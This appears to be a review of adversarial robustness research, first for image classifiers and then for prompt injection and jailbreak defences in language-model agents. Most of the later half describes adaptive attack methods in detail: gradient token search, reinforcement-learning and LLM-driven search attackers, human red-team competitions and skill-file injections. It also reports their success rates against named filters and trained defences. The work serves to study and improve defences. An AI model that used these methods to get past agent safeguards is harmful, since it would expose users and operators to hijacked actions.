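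The early evidence was encouraging. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) reports that the network, trained with the published code, kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack when each colour value of each pixel could change by at most 8 steps out of 255. The alterations also made sense to people. Changing a blank picture to raise the network's score for "cat" produced cat-like features, which researchers had previously seen in networks that really were robust.

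Zhang and colleagues first ran the check with the retrained last layer on the original evaluation, and it passed only 60% of the time. They then built a stronger attack in stages, testing each on 100 pictures:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Pictures made on a copy that averages the layers' scores | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging the gradient over the random noise | 27.5% |
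| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a new objective | 11.3% |

The largest drop came from attacking a modified copy of the defence. The third-highest rule masks the gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a simple average, made their pictures against this copy, and submitted them to the real defence. This was a transfer attack, but unlike the usual kind, its substitute was the defence itself with only the part that blocked the search changed. Readable alterations are also poor evidence of robustness, since the final attack produced some too.

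An earlier version of the attackers' report gave incorrect results because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the error. For the corrected attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered pictures and used a separate program to check them against the original defence. Anyone can check a successful attack by measuring the altered pictures and running them through the model. There is no equivalent check for a designer's conclusion that no attack exists, so the evidence for a defence depends heavily on how hard people have tried to break it. Zhang and colleagues write that defences supported only by experiments have all ended up broken, except for those based on adversarial training.

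## Adversarial training and certificates: preparing for every attack in a stated set

A defender who moves first can't train on future attacks, but the threat model limits what those attacks can be. If the attacker may change each colour value in a photograph by at most 8 steps out of 255, every possible attack on that photograph lies in a known set. In adversarial training, the defender searches this set for the worst attack and trains the model to withstand it. A certified defence instead comes with a proven limit on the damage any attack in the set can do.

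### The worst attack on a linear classifier

The defender can work out the worst attack exactly if the model is simple enough. A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one has the weights (2, −1, 1) and answers "plus" when the sum is above zero. For the inputs (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), whose correct answer is "plus", the sum is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.5. This is the margin, the amount the sum can fall before the answer becomes wrong.

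The attacker may change each input by at most 0.5. To push the sum down as far as possible, they lower the first and third inputs, which have positive weights, and raise the second, which has a negative one. The margin falls by 0.5 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5 × 4 = 2, from 1.5 to −0.5, so the classifier gets the point wrong. For any weights w₁ … wₙ and any limit ε,

worst-case margin = margin − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

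No attacker can do better, because changing one input can lower the sum by at most ε times the size of its weight. The formula therefore gives the second mover's best reply exactly, before the second mover acts. It also helps explain why changes too small to see can fool an image classifier, since a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values and a tiny shift in each can add up to a large shift in the total.

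Suppose the defender computes this attack once, adds the attacked point (0.1, 0.7, 0) to the training data, and ends up with the weights (1, 2, 1). The new classifier has a margin of 1.5 on both the original point and the attacked one, so the defence appears to work. But the sizes of the weights still add up to 4, so the attacker can bring the margin back to −0.5 by lowering all three inputs.

A defender who trains directly on the worst-case margin would look for weights such as (1, 0, 1). The ordinary margin is then only 1.1, but the attacker can reduce it by at most 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the answer stays correct under every allowed attack.

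### Attack, update, repeat

A neural network has no such formula, and finding the exact worst change to its input is intractable in general. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out to approximate it. They write the defender's goal as

minₘ E[ max over δ in S of L(m, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, S the set of allowed changes and E the average over pictures. L is a smooth measure of error, used because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. This is the defender-first game, and the attacker chooses a separate change δ for each picture.

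For CIFAR-10, the training loop ran as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled photographs.
2. Move each one to a random point within the allowed set.
3. Find the direction in which each colour value should change to raise the current network's loss, and move it 2 steps that way. If the total change exceeds 8, cut it back to 8. Do this seven times.
4. Adjust the network's parameters slightly to lower its loss on the altered photographs.
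5. Throw the altered photographs away and start again with the next batch.

The second and third steps are the PGD attack. The defence is only as good as this search, so Mądry and colleagues tested it by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at different points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find points with much higher loss, though they accepted that isolated ones might exist.

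The fourth step also needs a justification, since the defender wants to lower the worst-case loss, not just the loss on one set of altered pictures. Danskin's theorem shows that for smooth functions, a small update that lowers the loss at the worst attack also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet its conditions, but in the experiments the loss under attack fell steadily. Gao and colleagues prove that among networks of a given structure, a best first move exists, meaning a network at least as accurate under attack as any other. With a loss based on the margin, this is the network that solves the adversarial training problem, though training may not find it.

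### Stale attacks and weak ones

The defender could save a lot of work by making the attacks in advance. One method from the same period does this by training a network on pictures designed to fool other, similar networks. Mądry and colleagues found this ineffective against an attacker with full access, because PGD reliably finds new mistakes in the finished network. The linear classifier with weights (1, 2, 1) failed in the same way.

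Recomputing the attacks doesn't help if they are too weak. The attack that needs the least computation takes a single large step along the gradient. When the allowed changes are large, Mądry and colleagues found that this produces such a narrow range of pictures that the network learns to recognise them, and PGD still defeats it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows how suddenly this training can fail. With an allowed change of 4/255, a network trained this way kept 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. At 8/255, it still classified 84.89% of ordinary photographs correctly but none of the attacked ones. A modified one-step method kept 42.43%, so a single step can be enough if the designers take precautions.

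Network size also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn to classify images with ordinary training.

### How robust, and at what price

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. This early result held up well when RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published defences with AutoAttack, later measured 44.04%. An ordinary network on the same list had 94.78% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 0.00% under attack.

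The best figures are now much higher. The table lists RobustBench's leading models alongside the best undefended classifiers, as compiled by Bunzel (2026) in *VanillaBench*. ImageNet is a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed change to each colour value | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Most robust model, under AutoAttack | 75.28% | 62.12% |
| Most robust model, ordinary photographs | 93.6% | 78.80% |
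| Best undefended model, ordinary photographs | 99.5% | 91.0% |

Robust models are about 6 percentage points less accurate than undefended ones on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and 12 points less accurate on ImageNet. Part of this gap comes from differences in design and training data. Bunzel also compared each robust model with an undefended model of the same or similar structure, and found average gaps of 7.6 points for all CIFAR-10 entries and 8.5 for ImageNet.

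Both leading models use a technique from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). *MeanSparse* starts with a frozen, adversarially trained network. Whenever a value inside the network is close to its average over the training set, the technique replaces it with that average, which blocks many of the small shifts an attack causes. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. The replacement may also partly mask the gradient, so these gains deserve more caution than the baseline figures.

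RobustBench's newest entry dates from 2024, and other researchers have reported better ImageNet results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under attack and 83.9% on ordinary photographs. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, a 2025 conference paper, reports 71.54% under attack.

Most of this progress came from more computation and more data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues calculate that a 10-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. Their best CIFAR-10 network, which reached 74%, trained on 300 million artificial images and needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review from October, still describes this as the state of the art. For ImageNet,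 Wang and colleagues used more than five billion training samples, most of them at low resolution, and limited the computation by using attacks of only two or three steps.

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained many smaller networks to predict the effects of further scaling. They expect accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 to level off at about 90%, and estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. In their small study, people did no better than about 90% on the same attacked pictures, because some of the pictures no longer matched their labels. A change of 8 steps can turn a blurry horse into something most people wouldn't call a horse. The allowed set is therefore slightly too large for its purpose, and no classifier could score 100%.

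### Guarantees against attacks nobody has invented

All the percentages above come from attacks that somebody ran, so a better attack could lower them. A certificate limits the damage from the other side:

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the worst attack ≤ accuracy under any attack tried

The linear formula is a certificate, because it shows that the weights (1, 0, 1) will survive any change of at most 0.5 per input. For large neural networks, the best-known method is randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of a picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much protection the vote gives. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the network answers "cat" on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, the vote remains "cat" for every altered picture within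 a distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness, which runs from 0 to 1. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If p is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.64.

The proof works because moving the picture by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. When d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the network's answers can't change very often. Cohen and colleagues found the arrangement of the network's mistakes that would help the attacker most. Even then, the share of "cat" answers falls only to

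Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

In the example, an attacker who moves the picture by 0.5 can lower the share from 90% to no less than 61%. Lowering it to one half takes a change of at least 0.64. The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker chooses the change, so it covers attackers who know every parameter, as well as attack methods not yet invented.

The defender has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. More noise increases the certified distance for a given p, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify.

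On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy for distances below 0.5. Smoothing was then the only kind of certified defence that anyone had made work on this dataset. A distance of 0.5 is very short, though. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values, and an attacker who changes every value by 4/255, as RobustBench allows, moves the image by about 6.1, more than twelve times as far.

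The shape of the certified region depends on the noise used for smoothing. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes with other kinds of noise, along with several negative results about smoothing.

Another approach builds the limit into the network itself. The scores of such a network, called Lipschitz-bounded, can't change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. As with the linear classifier, if the margin is larger than the most the scores can shift, no attack in the set can succeed. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that artificial training images raised certified accuracy by up to 8 points. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5%, so each further gain took more new data than the last.

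A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures an attack's strength by the size of the region around the altered picture in which the smoothed network certifiably keeps giving the wrong answer. A system that receives such a picture would find a valid certificate for its mistake. Certified accuracy therefore describes performance on test pictures whose correct labels are known, and a live system can't use a certificate to determine whether a picture is genuine.

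### A line drawn across a digit

Even a perfect certificate covers only the allowed set of attacks, which researchers chose for convenience. Goodfellow explains that nobody can pay people to label every picture an attacker might produce. If the attacker may make only small changes to a labelled picture, the old label still applies and a computer can score the result. Goodfellow calls this a "toy game" for basic research, irrelevant to most practical security problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, researchers originally hoped that a solution to the toy game would carry over to other problems.

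They tested this on Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which was then the best defence of its kind. It classified 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack its designers tried, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it within that limit.

Gilmer and colleagues dropped the limit and required only that a person could still read the digit. In one attack they changed the background freely but left every pixel in or near the pen strokes alone, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another they drew a straight line across the picture at a random angle, trying new lines until the network got the digit wrong. This took a median of 6 attempts and required no knowledge of the network or its training data.

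A larger allowed set wouldn't solve the problem. The altered digits were so far from the originals, by every standard measure of distance, that a set large enough to contain them would also contain pictures of other digits. The limit also poorly matches what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but it is a large change by most of these measures.

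### Training for attacks outside the set

Adversarial training carries over to some attacks it didn't prepare for. Wang and colleagues trained their ImageNet network against attacks with limits on the change to each colour value. Its accuracy was 70.4% against attacks that instead had a limit on the straight-line distance used in smoothing, and 46.7% against attacks with a limit on the sum of all the changes. These were 14 and 13 points above the previous records. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that replacing the layer that cuts a picture into patches with a short stack of pattern-detecting layers improved robustness to the attacks used in training, and even more to attacks with the other two limits.

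These results concern neighbouring sets, all defined by the size of the change. Defended models do much worse against a wider range of attacks. MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark, tests them against many types. Average accuracy across the types had improved over time, but accuracy was below random guessing when the attacker could pick the type that worked best against each model. Accuracy can fall that low because the attacker steers the model towards wrong answers.

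*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, describes a different approach, continual robust training, by Dai and colleagues. The defender starts with a model trained against known attacks and trains it further whenever a new type appears. During training, a penalty discourages large shifts in the model's scores when an attacker alters the input, which should help the model stay robust to the earlier attacks too. The defender no longer tries to prepare for every attack in advance, and each new type works until the next update.

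## Language models: fixed test prompts against attackers who adapt

An attacker who alters a photograph can shift each colour value by a tiny amount, and a threat model can limit the total shift. A language model's prompt consists of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads, and an attacker can only swap one token for another. Researchers also have no agreed limit on how far an attacker may rewrite a prompt. In a jailbreak, the attacker may use practically any text. In a prompt injection, the attacker may use any text they can put where the model will read it, such as in an email or on a web page.

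### Why researchers went back to fixed lists

Gradients help much less with text than with images, because a small change in wording can change the model's response in large and unpredictable ways. The best-known gradient attack on language models, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to pick promising token swaps, tries them and keeps the best. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all, to optimise a string of 20 tokens. Mądry and colleagues' training loop needed only seven steps per photograph. Other automated attacks on language models are also slow and hard to tune, and skilled people routinely do better. In June 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* described research on automated prompt injection as still underdeveloped.

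Hiring skilled people for every test is expensive, so most designers of defences either reused published lists of prompts that had worked on earlier models or ran a standard attack such as GCG on a small compute budget, without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider these tests worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. A fixed list tests a defence in the attacker-first game, but a released defence has to survive the defender-first game.

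AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, shows how little a fixed list of attacks can reveal. It simulates an agent that uses tools such as email, messaging and travel booking, and it supplies its own attack templates. Each test pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal, and the software checks whether the agent carried out either one. When Nasr and colleagues ran the standard template against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no defence, the attack never succeeded, so a defence that did nothing would have scored perfectly. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found the same for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with seven templates and 130 pairs of requests and goals.

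### Twelve defences, four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences in a paper that came out in October 2025 and later appeared at USENIX Security. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had also broken many of the image defences.

The defences work in four ways:

- Prompting defences (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) change the text around the untrusted input, for example by repeating the user's request after it.
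- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign) train the model further on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) add a separate classifier that blocks suspicious text.
- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

All the attackers followed the same loop. They proposed a prompt, scored the result, kept the most promising attempts and revised them. For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed:

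- The gradient attacker was GCG, which they used only against RPO.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training. It read the method section of the defence's paper, saw how the defended system responded to its prompts, and was updated to favour the prompts that scored best.
- The search attacker used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. A scenario is one pairing of a user's request with an attacker's goal.
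- The human attackers were participants in an online competition.

The table gives the results for the eight defences tested on AgentDojo. The success rate is the share of scenarios in which the attack worked, and for the search it counts any success within 800 queries. The last column is the share of ordinary requests that the agent completed when nobody attacked it. The underlying model is Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

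| Defence | Fixed template | Adaptive search | Ordinary requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% (2% in its designers' test) | 96% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

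The other four defences did no better. Against RPO, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on 98% of harmful requests and GCG on 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker also succeeded on 100% of harmful requests against Circuit Breakers and in every case tested against StruQ. With Data Sentinel, the attacker tried to make the model do a different task from the one its user had set. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

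The three training defences used training attacks prepared in advance, and Nasr and colleagues compare the result with the failure of image classifiers trained the same way.

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also blocked harmless text that the agent needed, so the agent completed only about half as many ordinary requests. A filter can always lower the attack success rate by blocking more text. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their modest gains if tuned to a practical false alarm rate.

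The results for GPT-5 Mini are less one-sided. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and 47% with spotlighting, and the agent completed slightly more ordinary requests with spotlighting than without it. This is hard to reconcile with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompting defences offer no improvement over the undefended model. However, they ran the search only once per scenario and found that its results varied a lot between runs, so some of the 28-point difference may be due to chance. They expect that a larger search budget would also produce high success rates against GPT-5 Mini.

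### Five hundred people and one search program

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed text into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded, and tried again. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Even so, at least one participant succeeded on every challenge.

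The search attack and the competition overlapped on 29 scenarios, covering every defence tested on AgentDojo. The participants together succeeded on all 29, and the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as a success if anyone solved it, whereas the search had one run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. Much of the gap between the search and the participants as a group therefore came from having many people try.

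The share of individual submissions that succeeded was far lower. With MELON, it ranged from 0.0% to 2.4% depending on the model. It was sometimes higher with Spotlighting than without it, as on Gemini 2.5 Flash (43.7% against 28.8%). These rates are not a reliable measure of a defence's strength, because participants differed widely in skill and the scoring rewarded them for resubmitting shorter versions of attacks that already worked. Still, they show how a defence can stop nearly every attempt and fail against a persistent attacker.

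### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, reached a similar result seven months before Nasr and colleagues. They tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, using 100 test cases. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defence, and used GCG and related methods with objectives adapted to each defence. Every defence failed in more than half of the cases.

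Without a defence, the benchmark's original attacks succeeded against the Llama agent only 9% of the time. The defences lowered that rate further, but adaptive attacks succeeded against the defended agent more than 50% of the time. The rate rose because the original attacks were weak, not because the defences made the agent more vulnerable. To find out how much a defence helps, a tester therefore has to run the adaptive attack on the undefended model too. Nasr and colleagues did this, but Zhan and colleagues report only the original attacks' success rate for their undefended agents and did not measure how the defences affected ordinary use.

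Both studies gave the attacker a lot of information or many attempts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a much weaker attacker that learns only whether each injection succeeded, not which defence is in place or what the user asked for. A language model uses the earlier attempts to write one new injection per round for six rounds, and each injection has to work across several user requests.

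Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. On OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0.0% with the fixed template to 28.0%. The rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which removes suspected injections, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. The increases were smaller on models that were already resistant. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed template succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any defence, so every defence looked nearly perfect.

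The risk also depended on how much the user left to the agent. Some users specify the whole action, such as a new postal address. Others ask the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, so outside text determines the action. With no defence on GPT-4o-mini, the fixed template succeeded in 43.3% of cases where the user specified the action and 87.5% of cases where outside text determined it. With PIGuard and the adaptive attacker, the rates were 17.3% and 54.2%. An average over all requests therefore understates the risk for people who delegate most.

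*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured the effect of letting an attacker keep trying. One language model attacked another for up to 15 rounds in 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or scoring a vendor fairly. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, but the defender did not. Three models each played both roles, for 945 contests in total.

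| Defending model | Broken in round 1 | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

More attempts alone would raise these rates, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios, where the gain came from adapting rather than from repetition. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's responses won 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker with the same 15 attempts but no memory of them won none.

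They also saved 62 successful attack sequences as a fixed list and replayed them. The sequences worked again in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% against the other two. Transfer depended heavily on direction. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Even a list that an adaptive attacker has just written can make a different model look much safer than it is.

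### What held up, and at what cost

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, ran fixed and adaptive attacks on existing defences and on their own, called RETA. RETA trains a model to check, before each action, whether the action follows from what the user asked. The training examples come from an attacking model that earns a bonus for finding new kinds of attack. In an earlier experiment, an attacker without this bonus kept repeating a few successful patterns, and training the defended model on them raised the success rate of a family of attacks it hadn't seen from 25.7% to 30.7%.

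The table gives average results for five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The last two columns show how often the agent completed the user's request, first without an attack and then under adaptive attack.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Request completed, no attack | Request completed, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 61.9% | 57.5% |
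| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% | 65.4% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 54.6% | 59.6% |
| Meta SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 64.9% | 69.2% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 60.8% | 55.8% |

Four defences look almost equally good against fixed attacks, but their results differ widely against adaptive attacks. PIGuard then does no better than having no defence, while RETA's rate doesn't change.

The two attack columns are not strictly comparable. The fixed attacks used 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks were too expensive to run on all of them, so He and colleagues used 40 cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable. Some of the rise between the columns may therefore reflect harder cases. The small sample also makes RETA's results uncertain. Its worst result, 7.5% against one of the six attacks, means three successful attacks in 40, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost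 20%. RETA's designers ran these tests themselves. Under adaptive attack, the agent completed fewer user requests with RETA than with any other defence they tested, and He and colleagues found that RETA sometimes rejected outside information that the user's request required.

The defences that did best in Ma and colleagues' tests restrict what the agent may do instead of trying to recognise malicious text. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent and 6.4% against DRIFT, two defences of this kind. A third, CaMeL, was the most effective overall. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their study because an agent that fixes its plan before it reads outside text can't be diverted in most of their scenarios.

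The restrictions also stop the agent from doing some legitimate work. CaMeL reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of the five models. DRIFT lowered the share of requests that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent and a newer design, ROPE, reduced usefulness by at most 7 percentage points. Four of the people behind *AutoDojo* also designed ROPE.

Simple measures sometimes help against particular attacks. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to trust the main task over later additions that contradicted that task. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. They fell from 23 to none in the two scenarios built on forged authority, but stayed at 18 out of 45 in the password scenario.

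Filters can work better against jailbreaks than the prompt-injection results suggest. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards with an attacker that started from prompts that worked on the undefended model, then searched further against each safeguard. Five left the attack success rate within the margin of error of the undefended model's 74%. Only a guard model, a separate model that screens for harmful content, lowered it substantially, to 3%. Jailbreaks may be easier for guard models to detect because a request for weapon instructions is harmful in itself, while an injected instruction to send an email may look just like a legitimate one.

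### Models released in 2026

Developers now train against automated attackers as well as testing with them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* describes an attacking model that the company built because its latest models had saturated the common robustness tests. Its earlier models were nevertheless "highly vulnerable" to the new attacker's prompt injections. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red and reports that it became much more robust. This resembles adversarial training for images, except that no one has defined the set of attacks GPT-Red must cover.

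The clearest figures for models from the second half of 2026 come from their developers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, from September, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks. Astra's score is a large improvement on that set, but it does not measure how often an attacker who could study the model for a week would succeed.

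Independent tests of models from earlier in the year found the same pattern as the academic studies. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated jailbreaks on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three models confirmed each success. Fixed disguises almost never worked, but the strongest adaptive search broke Opus 4.8 on about 11% of requests. In November, *MetaPI* (2026) tested defences against adaptive prompt injection, mainly on DeepSeek-v4-flash, and concluded that no existing defence combined strong security with strong usefulness. Ma and colleagues report more favourable figures for Progent and ROPE.

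A low attack success rate on one route into a system is also a poor guide to the rates on other routes. *False Floors* (2026) cites a test in which 140 handcrafted attacks through a web browser all failed against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the paper's own tests, attacks hidden in skill files, which give an agent instructions for a particular kind of task, succeeded 50.5% of the time across five undefended models.

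### Why the rates don't line up

The results for PIGuard show how much a success rate depends on the test:

| Test | Underlying model | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues: up to 800 queries, filter's score visible | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| Same | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% |
| He and colleagues: average of six attacks, 40 vulnerable cases | Qwen3-4B | 3.3% | 33.8% |
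| Ma and colleagues: six rounds, only success visible | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Same | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 4.6% |

The success rate of adaptive attacks ranges from 4.6% to 71% because the models, tasks, budgets and access all differ. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank defences, since they tested each defence on its original benchmark and chose different attacks for different defences. The rise in success rate from fixed to adaptive attacks within each row is better evidence than comparisons between rows.

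Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, and they don't count a defence as secure if a few days of computing would defeat it. In practice the search needed much less. Among successful searches, the median was 13 queries against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the highest median for any combination of defence and model was 110. Many real attackers, however, wouldn't see the filters' scores. Knowing how a defence worked also helped. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

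An automated attacker can also be too weak. In *MetaPI*, a GPT model used as the attacker succeeded only 29% of the time because its safety training made it refuse to write injections. Jain and colleagues note the same limitation in their benchmark, where the success rate was still rising when they stopped at 15 rounds.

The number of attempts matters just as much. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the average success rate over all attempts from the share of goals achieved in at least one of N attempts. VentureBeat reports both kinds of figure from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by then. If each attempt had an independent 17.8%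 chance of success, about eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6% (1 − 0.822⁸ ≈ 0.79). Some attacks therefore probably work almost at once, while others fail nearly every time.

Testers of prompt injection can check whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. For jailbreaks, someone has to judge whether the answer was harmful, and the judge is usually a program. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured a success rate of 96.0% for one family of attacks with a key-word judge and 2.7% with a language model as the judge. They also asked for 100 responses to each unaltered harmful request. The key-word judge found at least one success for every request, and the language model found at least one for half of them. A language model judge can instead undercount successes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the grading model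 refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, and counting those refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points.

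## Why the second mover is hard to beat

Adaptive attackers have beaten image classifiers, detectors, prompt filters and specially trained language models, which work in very different ways. The max-min inequality guarantees that a defender in a zero-sum game never gains by moving first, but it doesn't explain these results because it allows the loss from moving first to be zero. Seven possible explanations for why the loss is so often large rest on different premises, and some hold up much better than others.

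### One success is enough

A defender has to handle every attempt correctly, while an attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model resists 99% of attempts, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. To keep the chance over 300 attempts down to 5%, the defender would have to cut the success rate per attempt from 1% to about 0.017%, or one in 5,800.

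The argument assumes that the attacker loses little by trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, a success is worth G, and the attacker loses c per attempt. Attacking is then worthwhile on average only when pG is greater than c. A spammer who pays one cent per message and gets 1% of them through spends a dollar per success. The intruder who tests patterned glasses at a guarded gate may be arrested after any failure, so a 1% chance of success may not be worth taking. Defenders can also increase c with bans and rate limits.

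The assumption that attempts are independent is easier to dispute. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every harmful request has a 1% chance on each attempt. It could also mean that one request in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, in which case 300 attempts at each request achieve no more than one. Any variation between requests lowers the average chance of at least one success in N attempts, because 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ rises more and more slowly as p grows. This fits the Claude Opus 4.6 tests that VentureBeat reported, where the success rate grew far more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if attempts were independent.

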